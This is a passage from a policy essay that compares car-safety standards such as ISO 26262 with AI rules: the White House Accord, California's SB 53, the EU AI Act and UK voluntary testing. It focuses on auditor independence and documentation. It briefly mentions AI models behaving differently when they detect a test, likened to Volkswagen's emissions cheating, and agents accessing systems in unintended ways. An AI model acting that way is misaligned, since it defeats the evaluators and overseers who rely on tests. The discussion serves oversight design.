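The scale gives a sensible result for the hospital summariser. As long as the system can only read records, its worst hazard is ASIL B, and a colleague of the developers could do the assessment. Once it can write prescriptions, its worst hazard is ASIL D, and the assessor must be independent of the developers' whole department. A company with twelve employees has no second department, so it would have to hire an outside assessor.

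### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard. ISO cannot inspect a factory or fine a company, so the standard has force only where a contract, a court or a vehicle regulator gives it force.

Contracts have the most direct effect. A carmaker can make compliance a condition of purchase, and a supplier that fails to deliver the agreed safety documents may lose its payment or its next order. Companies that build products on somebody else's AI model rarely have that bargaining power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, finds that developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations are often less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent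 the harm.

Courts can also use the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. In a 2009 ruling on a claim about airbags that had fired without a crash, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible, within reason, and that following usual industry practice is not enough. Compliance with ISO 26262 is therefore not a complete defence in Germany, but a carmaker that ignored the standard would have trouble justifying that decision.

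The EU's revised Product Liability Directive brings AI developers closer to this position. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive does not require a safety case, but a developer with no record of which model version a hospital was using could have to pay damages as a result.

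### Vehicle approval and automated driving

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The approval authority applies United Nations regulations, several of which require evidence similar to the work products of ISO 26262. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer has to document its safety concept and show how the system responds to faults and to difficult traffic. The authority, or a testing organisation it has designated (a "technical service"), then audits this evidence and tests the vehicle.

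Regulation No. 157 also requires auditors to be competent to assess against ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and they should have qualifications or training records to prove it. ISO 26262 therefore has an indirect role in the law, because a manufacturer can expect its auditors to think in the standard's terms.

Unlike the regulation, the UN's broader draft rules for automated driving systems use a safety case as their central document. The safety case must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer would have to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June. The working party prepared two versions because some countries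 approve vehicles in advance and others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

American carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not review a safety case first, but investigates afterwards and can order a recall. The Waymo school bus case followed this pattern. Under advance approval, a regulator would have examined Waymo's system before it carried passengers, but would not necessarily have found a fault that a later update introduced.

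### The White House Accord

AI models have no equivalent of vehicle approval in the United States. The nearest thing to a federal rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the Accord calls for four layers of control:

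1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff correct any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

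The Accord itself gave no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they plan to put technical controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

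The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

In ISO 26262 terms, the third layer is closer to a functional safety audit than to an assessment. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring software works and that staff respond to its alarms without judging whether the model is safe enough to release. The Accord also does not give the auditor's opinion any effect on a release. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino.

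### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), welcomes the Accord but objects that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The piece discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from rules that required qualified assessors.

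Even so, two of Desai's examples show that the gap is real. In one, a firm helps design a developer's controls and later evaluates them. In the other, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai recommends that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and state in their reports what they left out.

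Car engineers have already answered part of this criticism. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 would rule out the first example because it requires the assessor to be independent of the people who created the work. Regulation No. 157 sets out what its auditors must know. Neither requirement can be applied unchanged to general-purpose models, because no established qualification covers evaluating them. Desai thinks this evaluation needs both technical evaluators who understand attacks on models and assurance professionals who know how to examine controls and evidence. A recent offering from two standards organisations, AICPA and AIUC, combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

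An auditor's financial independence is harder to secure than their qualifications. An outside auditor is formally independent of the developer's managers, but if the team that wants the release chooses and pays the auditor, an internal department with a protected budget may be freer to object. The Accord's board committee could reduce this problem by appointing the auditor itself and controlling the contract.

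Government bodies that test models also need independence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Elected leaders have good reasons to want information about dangerous models. But outsiders would trust a favourable result less if the White House had praised the company's model and could also influence the testers.

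### California and the European Union

Unlike the Accord, SB 53 is a law. In their transparency reports, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

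Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this design on the grounds that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could entrench ineffective practices, while waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime. They also say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Much depends on choices the state is making now, such as how detailed the frameworks have to be. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

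The EU AI Act requires more documentation, but most of it goes to regulators and customers instead of the public. The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's design, training and testing, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It has to publish only a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

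For models with systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Signatories of the code of practice send the AI Office a report, which is the closest of these documents to a safety case. Signatories must normally involve independent external evaluators. They can skip this if their model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

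The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can appoint experts to test a model, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw the model. A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, for one violation of California's SB 53. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a provider can release one before the Commission has examined it.

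### The gaps in British rules

The UK has no law on frontier AI, but companies agree to let expert testers at its AI Security Institute test models before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to work with the industry to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

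The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks this is not enough. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. The committee praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

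Two of the ten gaps directly concern safety cases. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and companies do not have to produce safety evidence before release. A verifier needs a definition of acceptable risk to judge the evidence against, a legal right of access to the model, and someone with the power to stop the release if the evidence is poor. The committee's other gaps include the lack of all three. If Britain closed only the verification gap, inspectors would be well informed but could do little about a bad result.

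The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Its proposals include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but a select committee's recommendations do not bind the government.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What the company documents | Who sees it | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Work products, confirmation measures and a safety case | Assessors, and customers under contract | Rejection by the assessor, breach of contract, or weaker evidence in court |
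| UN Regulation No. 157 | Safety concept, analyses and test results | Approval authority and technical service | No approval, or its withdrawal |
| White House Accord | Controls, audit findings and corrections | Board committee | No legal penalty |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and incidents | The public for the first two, the state for the rest | Up to $1 million per violation |
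| EU duties for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, and risk assessments and incidents for the most advanced models | AI Office, with some information for customers | Fines, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| UK voluntary testing | Whatever the company agrees to share | AI Security Institute | No legal penalty |

### The dispute over compulsory records

Supporters of compulsory documentation want to be able to establish, after an incident, what a company knew. If an AI agent breaks into a government database, investigators need to know which model was running, which tests it had passed and who approved it. A company that chooses its own records can leave out any that would embarrass it. ISO 26262 makes this harder by requiring a justification for every missing work product and a named person to sign the release.

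The other main benefit is comparability. If one developer reports how often 10,000 automated attacks succeeded and another reports what five experts achieved in a week, a hospital cannot tell which model is safer. With a common list of records, the hospital would at least know where to look, but the list would not make the contents equivalent. Two car companies can both produce a hazard analysis yet give the same traffic situation different exposure ratings. Comparing models would also require common tests.

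Desai warns that an expensive assurance process would exclude smaller developers and says that expectations should match the risk. SB 53 exempts companies with lower revenue from its heaviest duties, which is simple to apply, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under a grade like the ASIL, a small company would have few duties if its product were harmless and many if the product could write prescriptions, but someone would have to check each company's grading.

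Companies also worry about trade secrets, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. UN Regulation No. 157 offers a workable compromise for vehicles. The manufacturer gives the authority a formal description and keeps its confidential analyses, which inspectors can read on its premises. SB 53 allows a developer to redact sensitive passages from what it publishes if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. Both arrangements protect secrets, but the public has to trust the inspectors, so how well they work depends on how independent the inspectors are.

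Official approval also takes time, which could delay repairs. A rule could let a developer install an urgent fix immediately and submit the paperwork within a few days, but it would need to define "urgent" narrowly, or companies would use the exception for ordinary updates.

The objection about paper compliance is the most serious. Official approval would not necessarily prevent another safety case like the Nimrod's. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in Europe and the United States because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. An auditor who had read only the company's test reports would have found nothing wrong. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so an inspector needs access to the deployed model as well as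 its file.

### What a rule modelled on ISO 26262 would add

Existing rules already contain fragments of the car industry's system. A legislator who wanted the rest would have to fill in at least these parts:

| Part of ISO 26262 | Closest existing rule for AI models | What the new rule would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Work products | The EU's list of technical documentation | Requirements, trace links, change records and test records for each release, with a reason for every omission |
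| Baseline | Model names and versions in EU and California documents | The prompt, filters, tools and serving software as well as the weights |
| Degrees of independence | The Accord's auditor and the EU code's external evaluators | Who qualifies, how independent they must be for each level of risk, and who pays them |
| Functional safety assessment | The EU code's report on why the risks are acceptable | An independent judgement on that report before release, and what happens after a rejection |
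| Agreement with suppliers | EU information for companies that build on a model | Supporting evidence, notice of changes and help with investigating incidents |

The assessment would be the largest change, because none of the AI rules described here requires an independent person to conclude that the safety argument holds before a model is released. A company's own policy can impose this requirement, but the company can amend that policy.

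The timing of the assessment would also have to change. A functional safety assessment leads up to the release for production, but the AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A rule for AI would therefore need to require one assessment before a model first gets access to the internet or the company's own systems, and another before customers can use it.

A law that copied ISO 26262 would still need to name an authority to receive the documents, because ISO leaves enforcement to others. Legislators could choose advance approval, as in Europe, or self-certification with recalls, as in the United States. Self-certification might be enough for a hosted model with limited access to other systems, because its provider can roll it back quickly. Advance approval is easier to justify for open weights and for agents that act on outside systems, because a rollback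 would come too late.
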